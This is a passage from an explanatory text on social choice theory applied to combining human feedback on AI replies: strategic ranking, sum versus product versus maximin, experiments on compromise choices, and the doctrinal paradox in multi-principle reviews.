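Evaluators can change a Borda result by ranking dishonestly. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly answered that the method was meant for honest people. Suppose the two evaluators who prefer B really rank A second and C last. If both report this honestly, A wins by 8 to 7. If one of them moves A to last place, A and B tie at 7. If both do, B wins by 7 to 6, and the rankings are the same as in the original five-evaluator table. Someone looking only at that table couldn't tell whether the two evaluators dislike A or ranked it last just to stop it from winning.

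People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under other ranking rules. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any rankings, always produce a single winner, and can elect at least three different options. Unless one person dictates the result, there is at least one set of rankings where someone can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. To benefit, a person usually needs to know a good deal about how the others will vote, and for some rules a false ranking that works is also hard to compute.

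When ratings are combined, the choice between mean and median can affect whether an evaluator gains by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators whose honest ratings of a reply are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls from 5 to 4, closer to that evaluator's honest rating, while the median stays at 6.

If your honest rating is below the median, lowering it changes nothing, and raising it can only push the median up, further from your view. The reverse holds if your rating is above the median. So if you only want the group's rating to be close to your own, you can't gain by lying.

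But the median can also be manipulated when people care about which option wins, as they often do. Suppose five evaluators, listed in the same order each time, rate A at 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and B at 3, 3, 0, 3 and 0. B wins with a median of 3 to A's 2. The third evaluator prefers A and can make it win by rating it 4 instead of 2, which raises its median to 4.

The median also does not reflect how strongly a minority objects. Ratings of 6, 6 and 0 have the same median as 6, 6 and 6. This is useful if a rater gave the zero only to pull the result down, but harmful if that rater was the only one to notice that the reply is dangerous.

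Ratings also offer a way around Arrow's theorem. With an odd number of people, ranking options by their median grade satisfies all five conditions once we restate them for grades. The restated independence condition allows the group's order of x and y to depend on people's grades for x and y, which contain more information than each person's order of the two. Arrow's framework left grades out, but late in life he acknowledged that they could offer a way around the theorem. This approach works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good" and "acceptable". If their standards could differ in any way at all, the grades provide no more information than rankings would, and a closely related theorem applies.

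### The sum, the product and the worst off

If we know how much each option benefits each person, we can use more than people's rankings to choose one. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that using this richer information is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. There are three main rules for using it. The utilitarian sum picks the option with the highest total benefit, u₁ + … + uₙ, where uᵢ is the benefit to person i. The Nash product picks the option with the highest product of benefits, u₁ × … × uₙ. Maximin picks the option with the highest benefit to whoever benefits least from it.

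*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) uses cases like the following, in which health proposals lower the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size.

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups, in dollars | Sum | Product | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101, 101, 1 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Second | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The sum favours the first proposal, and the other two rules favour the second. The product changes in proportion to each group's benefit. Moving from the first proposal to the second roughly halves the benefit for two groups but multiplies the third group's by 51.

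The product is less extreme than maximin. If the first proposal gave the third group a little over $13 instead of $1, it would have the higher product. Under maximin, the second proposal would still win until the third group's share under the first passed $51, even though the second proposal gives each of the other groups $50 less.

These rules belong to one family, which Moore and colleagues credit to Moulin. In its usual form, we add up u^(1−α) / (1−α) for each person, where α measures aversion to inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, letting it approach 1 gives the product, and increasing it without limit gives maximin. An α of just 0.5, which amounts to adding square roots, is enough to change the answer here, with the second proposal winning by 21.4 to 21.1.

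### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Arrow used rankings because it seemed meaningless to add a quantity in one person's mind to a quantity in another's. Each of the three rules has to make a different assumption about how benefits compare between people. We can see these assumptions by changing only how we record the third group's benefits.

| Change to the third group's figures | Sum picks | Product picks | Maximin picks |
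|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | Second | Second |
| Multiply by 100 (cents instead of dollars) | Second | Second | First |
| Add 60 (a saving the group already had) | First | First | First |

The sum requires a common unit, so that a gain of 10 is the same size for everyone. Each person's zero point doesn't matter, because adding 60 to all of one group's figures raises both options' totals equally.

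Comparing options by the product of people's benefits does not require a common unit. Multiplying one group's figures by 100 multiplies every option's product by 100, so their order stays the same. But each person's benefits must be measured from the right zero, which in bargaining theory is the disagreement point, or what people get if they reach no agreement. The product also stops making sense if benefits can be negative, since two large losses multiply to a positive number, which would count as a gain.

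Maximin requires people's levels of benefit to be comparable, so that we can tell who is worse off, but it doesn't depend on the size of the differences. For example, squaring everyone's benefits wouldn't change which option maximin picks.

These requirements are easy to meet in theory for money, although a dollar may matter more to one group than to another. They are much harder to meet for ratings of AI replies, because people use the scale differently and it has no natural disagreement point. Measuring each person's strength of preference more precisely doesn't help by itself. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains if we can measure each person's benefits on a numerical scale but can't compare them between people.

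### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi defended the sum by asking what an impartial person would choose. Suppose you must pick one of the two health proposals without knowing which group you will belong to, and each is equally likely. The first proposal gives you an expected benefit of 203 / 3, or about 68, and the second gives you 51 for certain, so you choose the first if you maximise your expected benefit. Because the expected benefit is the total divided by the number of groups, maximising it always picks the same proposal as the sum.

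The numbers in this argument have to be utilities, not dollars. Many people would reasonably take a certain $51 over a gamble that leaves them with $1 a third of the time. If utility were the logarithm of the dollars saved, adding utilities would rank the options the same way as multiplying dollars, and Harsanyi's argument would support the second proposal. Some apparent disagreements between the sum and the product are therefore about what the numbers measure.

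The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to defend maximin. He also objected that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. A person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but under the first proposal one group bears the loss and other people get the gain.

Harsanyi's second argument, a theorem from 1955, doesn't require anyone to imagine being somebody else. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so justifying equal weights still requires some way of comparing utilities between people.

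A standard objection, from the economist Peter Diamond, is that a group shouldn't treat gambles the way one person does. For example, two patients need the same drug equally badly, and there is only one dose. The total benefit is the same whichever patient gets it, so the group should be indifferent between them. Expected utility theory then requires the group to be indifferent between choosing a patient outright and tossing a coin. But tossing a coin seems fairer, because it gives both patients a chance. Defenders of the sum can keep it by counting fair treatment as a benefit, but somebody then has to decide how much fairness is worth to each patient.

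## What people choose when they must settle others' conflicting preferences

Three of the five evaluators ranked the replies A, B, C, and the other two ranked them B, C, A. Theorists can defend either A or B as the right choice, but most people who see rankings like these choose B. In the 2021 version of their study, Ambuehl and Bernheim showed 405 Swiss students the same pattern with different labels, and 86% picked the option that corresponds to B, while 13% picked the one that corresponds to A, the majority winner.

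### Choosing for five strangers

Each student acted as a planner for groups of five online workers. Every worker would do one of five jobs for $15, such as transcribing audio or filtering hate speech, and had ranked the jobs beforehand. The planner saw how the workers ranked three ways of dividing up the jobs and chose the one that seemed best for the group. The options were shown as abstract symbols, so planners couldn't overrule a worker whose tastes they thought foolish. One in four planners saw a real group among the others but didn't know which it was, so any choice might affect real workers. The choices didn't affect the planners' own pay.

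The planners made choices for 17 patterns of rankings. Many of these patterns set a majority winner against a compromise option, and they differ in how strongly a rule must favour compromise to pick the compromise option. A scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for last favours compromise more when s is higher. Suppose three workers rank the options A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. A gets 3 points and B, which is second on every list, gets 5 × s, so B wins if s is above 0.6. If the split is four to one instead, B wins only if s is above 0.8. A planner who picks B in the first case and A in the second is therefore acting as if s were between 0.6 and 0.8.

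The table shows five of the patterns, relabelled so that A is always the majority winner and B the compromise option.

| Rankings | B wins if s is above | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × A, B, C; 2 × B, C, A | 0.33 | 13% | 86% |
| 3 × A, B, C; 1 × B, A, C; 1 × B, C, A | 0.50 | 37% | 63% |
| 3 × A, B, C; 2 × C, B, A | 0.60 | 38% | 61% |
| 3 × A, B, C; 1 × B, A, C; 1 × C, B, A | 0.67 | 60% | 39% |
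| 4 × A, B, C; 1 × C, B, A | 0.80 | 70% | 29% |

In the third row, B is nobody's favourite and loses under Borda by 3 points to 2.5, yet 61% of planners chose it.

### The rules that fit

Ambuehl and Bernheim compared each planner's choices with the predictions of 22 rules, plus a spiteful version of each rule that reverses the workers' rankings. They assigned each planner to the rule most likely to have produced those choices, allowing for some random errors. They gave less credit for matching rules that often produce ties, because such rules are harder to contradict.

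About 62% of planners fitted a scoring rule with s above 1/2, which favours compromise more than Borda does. The two most common types were Borda itself and rules with s close to 1, which mostly minimise the number of people who get their last choice. Together they accounted for 30 to 40% of planners. Fewer than 5% fitted majority rule, and 1% or fewer fitted plurality. Since plurality is probably the easiest rule to apply, planners don't seem to have been just saving effort. Counting every rule that picks the majority winner when there is one raises the majoritarian share to 10.6%, though some of that increase would occur by chance.

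The assigned rules fit the planners' choices well. For 42% of planners, the rule matched their choices in every case, and the average planner acted as if choosing at random in only 1.7 of the 17 cases. Ambuehl and Bernheim also looked for clusters of planners who resembled one another more than they resembled any listed rule. The largest cluster contained under 5% of planners, and its typical choices differed in one case from those of a rule with s close to 1.

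The exact value of s is less certain than planners' general preference for compromise. Planners saw the rankings in one of three layouts, and Borda was more common than the rules with s close to 1 in two of them but less common in the third. Planners' choices could also fit a rule without their adding up points, since someone who thinks "avoid last choices unless a large majority wants otherwise" could make most of the same decisions.

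Tests with four options can separate majority rule from scoring rules more cleanly. In one test, two of five workers ranked the options A, B, C, D, and the other three ranked them B, A, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B. A beats every other option by 3 to 2, so majority rule picks A. A and B each have two first places, one second place and one last place, but B's remaining place is second and A's is third, so any scoring rule that gives fewer points for each lower place puts B ahead of A. In this test, 69% of planners chose B and 21% chose A. Only 11.6% chose the majority winner in both this test and another like it.

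Majorities still mattered to the planners. When two options had the same numbers of first, second and last places, 62% chose the one that won head-to-head and 37% chose the other. With only two options and a 3–2 split, 99% chose the majority's favourite. In these experiments, then, people rejected majority rule only when there was a third option.

### Guessing how strongly people feel

A third option could matter because it helps planners guess how strongly the workers feel. Ambuehl and Bernheim tested this with the rankings in the second row of the table, where 63% of planners had chosen B over A and almost nobody wanted C. When they made C unavailable but kept it in the rankings, 57% of planners still chose B. When they also removed C from the rankings, so that planners saw only that three workers preferred A and two preferred B, B's share fell to 0.7%.

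So people's choices violate Arrow's independence condition, or something close to it. No worker had changed their mind about A and B, yet nearly all the planners switched to A or stayed with it once they couldn't see how the workers ranked C. Presumably many had noticed that one worker ranked A below the unpopular C, and took this to mean that the worker strongly disliked A.

But the test doesn't prove that planners were guessing at intensity. A planner who simply dislikes giving anyone their third choice would also switch when the third place disappears from the screen. To separate these explanations, Ambuehl and Bernheim asked planners how much money they thought a typical worker would need to do a first-, second- or third-choice job. These beliefs imply a value of s for anyone who wants to maximise total benefit, measured in money. For example, if they think second choices are nearly as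 good as first, s should be close to 1.

Planners whose beliefs implied a higher s tended to act on a higher s, but the link was weak. Across work tasks and political donations together, a 0.1 increase in the implied s was associated with an increase of only about 0.02 in the s that fitted their choices. For work tasks alone, the link was not statistically significant. Planners who favoured compromise over work tasks also tended to favour it over political donations, although their beliefs about intensity in the two areas were unrelated. This suggests that many people care about avoiding last choices for its own sake, though noisy answers about money may hide some of intensity's effect.

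The study has since appeared in the American Economic Review (2026) under a new title, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*. Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that ranks matter to people both in themselves and as a way to guess how much others care.

### Political donations, other countries and legislators

The Swiss planners also chose which of five political parties should receive 30 francs, on behalf of five citizens who had ranked the parties. Symbols again hid the parties' identities. On the seven patterns used for both tasks, the share of planners whose choices fitted a rule with s above 1/2 was 13.6 percentage points lower for donations than for work. For donations, more planners fitted either Borda or a group of rules, including plurality and majority rule, that can't be distinguished from one another using these seven patterns.

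Individual planners were fairly consistent between the two tasks. The rule that best fitted a planner's work choices predicted 76% of their political choices. A rule drawn at random from those that fitted the planners would have predicted 65%. So although the task affects how much people favour compromise, some people favour it more than others in both tasks.

Ambuehl and Bernheim repeated a shorter version with 805 people in the United States and 712 in Sweden, who directed about $20 to one of four charities. The results were very similar in the two countries, with no statistically significant difference, although the researchers had expected that different political traditions might produce different rules. Compromise was again popular. In the two four-option tests that separate majority rule from scoring rules, 8.0% of the Americans and 5.8% of the Swedes chose the majority winner both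 times.

German legislators make similar choices. For *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to choose which of three unnamed political foundations should receive €30, and 423 responded. One of the six preference patterns exactly matched that of the five evaluators, and in that case about three quarters of the legislators chose B and about a fifth chose A. Across all six patterns, legislators chose the compromise option 55% of the time, and members of the German public 53%. Legislators from centrist parties favoured compromise more than those from parties further to the left or right, but party preference made no such difference among the public.

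Legislators in this study also estimated how much a typical citizen would pay for a donation to go to the citizen's first, second or third choice. The averages were about €17.80, €6.40 and −€0.70. By these estimates, getting your first choice instead of your second is worth more than getting your second instead of your third, which implies an s of about 0.38, lower than Borda's. If the legislators had maximised total willingness to pay according to their own estimates, they would have chosen the majority winner 64% of the time. They chose it 41% of the time, so they compromised much more often than their estimates justified.

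The members of the public predicted what legislators and other citizens would choose on two of the patterns, with a bonus for accuracy. They expected the majority winner to be more popular than the compromise option, but both groups chose the compromise option more often.

Ambuehl worked on both studies and the method is the same, so the German results are a useful extension, not an independent replication.

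### When people know the size of each benefit

Planners who see only rankings have to guess how much is at stake for each person, but Moore and colleagues told participants exactly how much each group would gain. Adults in the United States imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. A proposal might reduce waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or lengthen people's lives. The researchers always asked which proposal was the "best compromise".

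Moore and colleagues began with all the scenarios in which each proposal gives each group a benefit of 1, 51 or 101. After they removed duplicates, 19,657 remained, and the utilitarian sum and the Nash product selected different proposals in only 162 of them, or 0.8%. The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the two rules selected different proposals and 11 in which they selected the same one.

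Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. The proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area on the bar chart, and the proposal with the highest product filled the largest volume on the three-dimensional chart. The next table shows how many of the 102 participants in each condition gave each answer.

| Charts shown | Product's choice (of 216) | Sum's choice (of 216) | Third proposal (of 216) | Shared choice when the rules agreed (of 132) |
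|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 | 56 |
| Area | 165 | 26 | 25 | 97 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 | 33 | 85 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 | 100 |

People preferred the product to the sum by a wide margin in every condition. The charts probably didn't steer them towards it, since support for the product was highest with the area chart, which should have helped the sum. The answers without charts are harder to trust, because 29% of them went to a proposal that neither rule favoured. Even when the rules agreed, only 42% of answers matched their shared choice, not much above the 33% expected from guessing.

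The main experiment was also narrower than it looks. When every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product have different outright winners only in the choice described earlier, where one proposal gives the three groups 101, 101 and 1 and the other gives each group 51. Ties aside, participants therefore faced the same conflict repeatedly, with a different third proposal or a different kind of benefit. The proposal that gives each group 51 also wins under maximin and under the sum of square roots.

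A second set of scenarios is more informative because benefits could take any value from 1 to 101. Picking the highest sum and picking the highest product gave different results in about 17% of these, and the proposal with the highest product didn't have to be an equal split. For example, a proposal worth 1, 17 and 90 to the three groups has a slightly higher sum than one worth 5, 53 and 48 (108 against 106) but a far lower product (1,530 against 12,720). Participants again preferred the proposals with the highest product, although they saw only numbers in this version.

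### Tests against other rules

Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a rule that takes the total benefit and subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. They varied the penalty from zero, which gives the utilitarian sum, to a maximum at which only the gaps count. Whenever the two rules selected different options, participants preferred the one selected by the product, whatever the size of the penalty. At two penalty sizes, however, the rules selected the same option in every scenario tested. A moderate dislike of inequality could therefore explain people's choices as well as the product does.

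Participants strongly preferred the product's choices to maximin's as well. The two rules never have different outright winners when the only possible benefits are 1, 51 and 101, so comparing them requires other values. For example, if one proposal gives the groups 90, 90 and 40 and another gives each of them 45, the product picks the first and maximin picks the second.

This helps reconcile the results with older experiments that seem to favour total benefit. Moore and colleagues cite studies by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which people preferred maximising the total to maximising the smallest share. Someone who chooses 90, 90 and 40 over 45 for everyone has rejected maximin, but could be following either the sum or the product. To show which one people prefer, an experiment has to include cases where the two favour different options. Moore and colleagues knew of only one earlier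 study that had compared them. In that study, Binmore and colleagues found it harder to push participants towards the option with the largest sum.

Whether choosers have a personal stake may also matter. Ambuehl and Bernheim note that people tend to maximise total benefit in experiments where they choose without knowing which place in the group they will occupy. These experiments are Harsanyi's thought experiment with real money, so the choosers are partly choosing a gamble for themselves. The planners and the participants in the health scenarios had nothing to gain personally, and they gave more weight to whoever would lose out. An AI system choosing between users' preferences is in a position more like theirs.

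The choice between sum and product matters more in practice the more often the two rules disagree. Moore and colleagues checked how often this happens in three existing datasets, after converting each into options with numerical benefits.

| Dataset | What it contains | Cases where sum and product disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | Values for and against actions in moral dilemmas | 1,521 of 98,694 (1.5%) |
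| NLPositionality | Judgments by annotators from different backgrounds | 3 of 291 (1.0%) |
| Moral Machine | Choices about whom a self-driving car should spare | 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) |

Moore and colleagues call these figures ballpark estimates because they vary dramatically with the kind of numbers used as inputs. On this evidence, the two rules usually give the same answer. But a system that makes millions of decisions would still face many cases where they differ, and in those cases somebody is likely to get very little.

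### Compromise, equality or wording

People may favour B, or 51 for everyone, because they want to avoid a bad result for anyone, because they want equal results, or just because they are responding to the word "compromise".

Equality can't fully explain these choices. In the third and fifth rows of the first table, B gives all five workers their second choice, which is as equal as a ranking can show. Someone who wanted equality above all would choose B both times, but the share choosing B fell from 61% to 29% when the majority for A grew from three workers to four. In the health scenarios, people also preferred the product to a rule based only on the gaps between groups. Such a rule would rate a benefit of 1 for everyone the same as a benefit of 51 for everyone. People seem willing to accept some inequality if enough others gain from it, but they resist leaving anyone with almost nothing.

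The wording is a more serious problem for the health scenarios. Moore and colleagues asked for the "best compromise" throughout, and a proposal that gives one group almost nothing is a poor compromise, even if it does the most good overall. We can't tell how many participants would have switched if asked which proposal was best. The planners in the Swiss experiment had to choose what was best for the group, and most still favoured compromise options. The word alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but it may well have increased the product's lead.

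Choosing what seems best for a group is not quite the same as judging what is fair to its members. A planner might choose B out of kindness while thinking the majority had a right to A. The University of Zurich's *Choosing for others*, a short summary of the published study, also goes beyond what the planners did when it presents their choices as evidence of what people consider fair.

Ambuehl and Bernheim also asked the Americans and Swedes more directly to compare a political candidate whom most citizens either love or hate with one who is nobody's favourite but whom most would find acceptable. 80% said that the second better represented the will of the citizens. Those whose earlier choices had favoured compromise were only slightly more likely to say so.

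### The people and the stakes

All the participants lived in Switzerland, the United States, Sweden or Germany, which are broadly similar wealthy democracies. The Swiss students had a median age of 23, and 70% placed themselves on the political left, although the general population samples suggest that this made little difference. Only 16% of the German legislators responded. The health experiment had the narrowest sample, because it included only US adults who had first passed a test on reading the three-dimensional charts.

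The stakes for the people affected were also modest. At worst, a worker had to do a tedious job for $15, or a small donation went to a cause that somebody disliked. The health scenarios mentioned larger benefits, including longer lives, but were hypothetical.

The planners also had no reason to suspect the workers of ranking dishonestly. A planner who thought some workers had put a strong rival last on purpose might pay less attention to last-place rankings.

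The planners also didn't know why anyone had ranked an option last, so the experiments measure only how people choose without that information. People who settle disagreements about AI replies often know the reasons or can ask. An evaluator may rank a reply last because its tone is irritating or because it recommends a dangerous dose, and most people would surely treat those objections differently.

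## Judgments that depend on one another

A developer who wants to know why reviewers reject a reply can ask whether it meets each of several requirements and whether it is acceptable overall. The answers depend on one another, since a reply that fails any requirement can't be acceptable. Even if each reviewer answers consistently, the majority's answers may contradict one another.

### Three judges and a contract

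Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts. In an example from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
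| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two judges accept each premise, but only Judge 3 accepts both, so the majority finds a valid contract, a breach and no liability. A group can even contradict itself when all its members agree on the conclusion. List and Pettit describe three employees voting on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think the cost is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase.

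Writers often use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" as names for this same problem, though Mongin (2012) insists they are distinct. In List and Pettit's account, the doctrinal paradox is that a court can get different results depending on whether it votes on the premises or the conclusion. The discursive dilemma is the more general problem that majority votes on linked questions can produce inconsistent answers.

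How often this happens depends on how popular the premises are. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* considers a large group whose members judge two premises independently. If each member has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, both premises will almost certainly win a majority. But each member has only a 36% chance of accepting both, so the conclusion will almost certainly lose. The same happens whenever the chance of accepting each premise is between 50% and about 71%. If members are more likely than not to reject one of the premises, the conflict almost never occurs.

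### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group of at least two people must judge the propositions P, Q, "P and Q", and "not (P and Q)". No aggregation rule can meet all six of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What a group could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments | Discuss the questions until views are similar enough in structure |
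| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who holds which judgments | Let one person decide |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, in the same way for all propositions | Vote on some propositions and derive the rest |
| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition or its negation | Leave some questions open |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation | Tolerate contradictions |
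| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted | Ignore some implications |

The court example shows why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach". P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it hasn't accepted the negation, "not both". But "P and Q" implies P, which the group hasn't accepted. List extends the proof to groups of any size.

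The result resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings. Systematicity seems the easiest condition to give up, because it prevents a group from treating a premise as a reason for a conclusion, which is how most people reason. But according to List, allowing a different rule for each proposition isn't enough if the propositions have more complex logical links and the group must respect unanimous judgments. The group's judgment on some propositions then has to depend on its judgments on others.

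A group can also avoid contradictions by leaving questions open, but it may then reach no decision. With three linked questions, accepting only answers that more than two thirds of the members support guarantees consistency. In the court, no answer has that much support, so the judges would decide nothing. *Classification aggregation* (2026) cites later proofs of approximate versions of the paradox, which apply even to rules that allow occasional contradictions.

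### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The two standard solutions are premise-based voting, in which the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion, and conclusion-based voting, in which it votes only on the conclusion. The court would find the defendant liable under premise-based voting but not under conclusion-based voting.

Premise-based voting gives the group reasons for its decision, so a defendant who loses can challenge the finding that there was a contract. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, attribute this argument to Pettit, who thinks citizens should be able to contest decisions by questioning the reasons for them. But requiring a group to agree on reasons can block a decision that everyone supports. In List's example, all the legislators want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious and one for economic.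 A majority rejects each reason, so if they voted on the reasons, the habitat would get no protection.

Which procedure is more accurate depends on which questions people can judge well. Suppose each member is right 65% of the time on each of two premises, independently of the other premise and the other members. When both premises are true, a member accepts both 0.65² ≈ 42% of the time. With 101 members, voting on the conclusion would then give the correct answer about 6% of the time, and voting on the premises would do so more than 99% of the time. The gap is smaller with three members.

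| What is true | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 52% | 38% |
| One premise | 80% | 87% |
| Neither premise | 92% | 96% |

Conclusion-based voting does better when the conclusion is false, partly because members can reject it for the wrong reason and still be right. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion-based voting can be more accurate overall when the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the premises are rarely true. In the three-member example, it is more accurate if each premise is true less than about 56% of the time. Under their assumptions, premise-based voting is always better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons.

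These calculations assume that people can judge each premise separately. In List's example, experts on a committee deciding whether a space shuttle is safe may sense that something is wrong without knowing which part is faulty. Suppose one part is faulty and each expert has a 60% chance of reporting a fault, but only a 30% chance of blaming the right part. In a large committee, a majority would say that the shuttle is unsafe, but for each part, a majority would say it is sound, so premise-based voting would approve the launch.

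A judge who cares only about the outcome never gains by lying under conclusion-based voting, but can gain by lying under premise-based voting. For example, Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, and so opposes liability. If the judges vote on the premises, Judge 1 can prevent a finding of liability by falsely denying that there was a contract. But judges who care about getting each premise right have no reason to lie under premise-based voting.

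Whoever chooses between the two procedures can influence the result. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who named the doctrinal paradox, note that in such cases the choice of voting method determines the outcome. People can also disagree about which propositions are the premises, since some may be more certain of the conclusion and reason backwards from it. It therefore seems wise to choose the procedure before anyone sees the votes.

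### Which procedure people prefer

*How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* was the first behavioural study of this choice. In it, Bonnefon asked 1,092 people about a committee deciding whether to move an employee to a new position. In one version, the position required someone young and trilingual. Four of the seven committee members thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Other versions replaced "trilingual" with strong management experience, which young people seldom have, or described a position that nobody wanted.

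| Position | Requirements | Preferred premise-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Easy to combine | 35% |
| Unwanted | Hard to combine | 42% |
| Coveted | Easy to combine | 50% |
| Coveted | Hard to combine | 52% |

The other participants preferred conclusion-based voting or were neutral. Premise-based voting would have moved the employee, so people favoured it more when the move would benefit her. They also favoured it slightly more when the requirements were hard to combine, perhaps because few candidates would satisfy most of the committee on both. Preferences were much more closely linked to perceived simplicity than to either of these factors. On average, participants found conclusion-based voting simpler, and those who found it simpler tended to prefer it, although some may have called it simpler because they already liked it.

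Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same people would switch procedures when only the wording changed. Seven experts had judged whether an employee was competent and whether he was motivated, with the same four, four and two votes as before. Of 260 participants, 61% followed the votes on the separate qualities and concluded that he was "competent and motivated". When they later saw the same pattern of votes for "incompetent" and "unmotivated", only 45% followed the separate votes and reached the unfavourable conclusion.

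In a second experiment, 244 new participants judged whether the employee was "competent or motivated". Three of the seven experts credited him with each quality, and five credited him with at least one. This time a vote on the conclusion favoured him, and 57% of participants followed it. When the wording was "incompetent or unmotivated", 44% followed the vote on the conclusion. In both experiments, people leaned towards whichever procedure helped the employee. Participants always saw the positive wording first, so the order may have contributed to the shift, though Bonnefon thinks this is unlikely.

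This can be rational, because someone who thinks calling a good employee incompetent is worse than overlooking a bad one has a reason to prefer the procedure that makes the first mistake less likely. But Bonnefon could not tell whether people were choosing procedures deliberately or just reacting to the wording. If they were just reacting, whoever writes the question can influence which procedure a group adopts. It is also unclear whether people would be as lenient towards AI replies, since they have little reason to treat them kindly.

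### Settling conflicting arguments

Sometimes the linked judgments are arguments that undermine one another. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) asked 400 people in the United States how ten-member committees should settle such conflicts. In one of the six cases each person read, a virologist says a flu is a dangerous pandemic, so the government should stock up on medicine. Journalists say the virologist has a financial interest in the companies that make the medicine, and the virologist's employer denies this. Six committee members believe the employer and four believe the journalists. Participants could say that the committee should conclude in favor of stocking up, or that it should declare itself undecided and postpone the decision.

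Across all the cases, participants chose the majority's conclusion 64% of the time. They chose it less often when the majority was six to four than when it was nine to one. They also chose it less often when the decision would harm somebody, such as banning a football player (59% of the time, compared with 68% otherwise). Telling participants that all the members would have to defend the decision, or share the blame if it was wrong, made no detectable difference. This is surprising because a supposed advantage of staying undecided is that no member has to defend a conclusion they rejected.

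The experiment tests whether people would leave a question open to avoid overruling a minority, and mostly they would not. It doesn't show whether people prefer premise-based or conclusion-based voting. In the flu case, the six members who trust the virologist would presumably also accept the conclusion, so both procedures give the same answer. Awad and colleagues also caution that they tested outcomes without explaining the rules behind them.

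### A reply that meets every principle and still fails

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a plan to open a café, and the assistant replies that the café will probably fail because the rent is too high. The developer wants replies to be accurate, respectful and specific enough to act on. Each of five reviewers accepts a reply only if they think it meets all three principles.

| Reviewer | Accurate? | Respectful? | Specific? | Acceptable? |
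|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A system trained on the majority's answer to each principle would learn that the reply is accurate, respectful and specific. If it then approved every reply that met all three principles, it would learn to write more replies like this one, even though four of the five reviewers reject it. The developer could at least see which principles the system had marked as met, and correct how it assesses "specific" without changing the other two.

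A system trained on the majority's verdicts would learn to avoid such replies, but this example wouldn't teach it why, because two reviewers want more detail, one dislikes the tone and one doubts the facts. The system might wrongly infer that it should never tell people their plans will fail. With many examples, it could learn how reviewers weigh the principles against each other, which separate votes on each principle leave out. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) tries to recover these priorities from human preference data.

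Training on the share of reviewers who say yes, instead of the majority answer, doesn't fully solve the problem. A system that treated the three principles as independent would multiply their shares (80%, 80% and 60%) and predict that 38% of reviewers accept the reply, when only 20% do. The prediction is too high because the objections to each principle come from different reviewers, which can't be worked out from the separate shares.

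The developer can preserve this information by keeping each reviewer's answers together and also asking for an overall verdict. The developer can then check the facts that Reviewer 3 doubts, though facts are unlikely to settle Reviewer 2's complaint about tone. If reviewers often reject replies that they say meet every principle, the list of principles is probably incomplete.

Writing the principles down still leaves judgments to be combined. Halpern and colleagues point out that it moves the problem to the principles themselves, because people must first agree on them and someone must still decide what to do when they conflict.

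## How AI systems combine human feedback now

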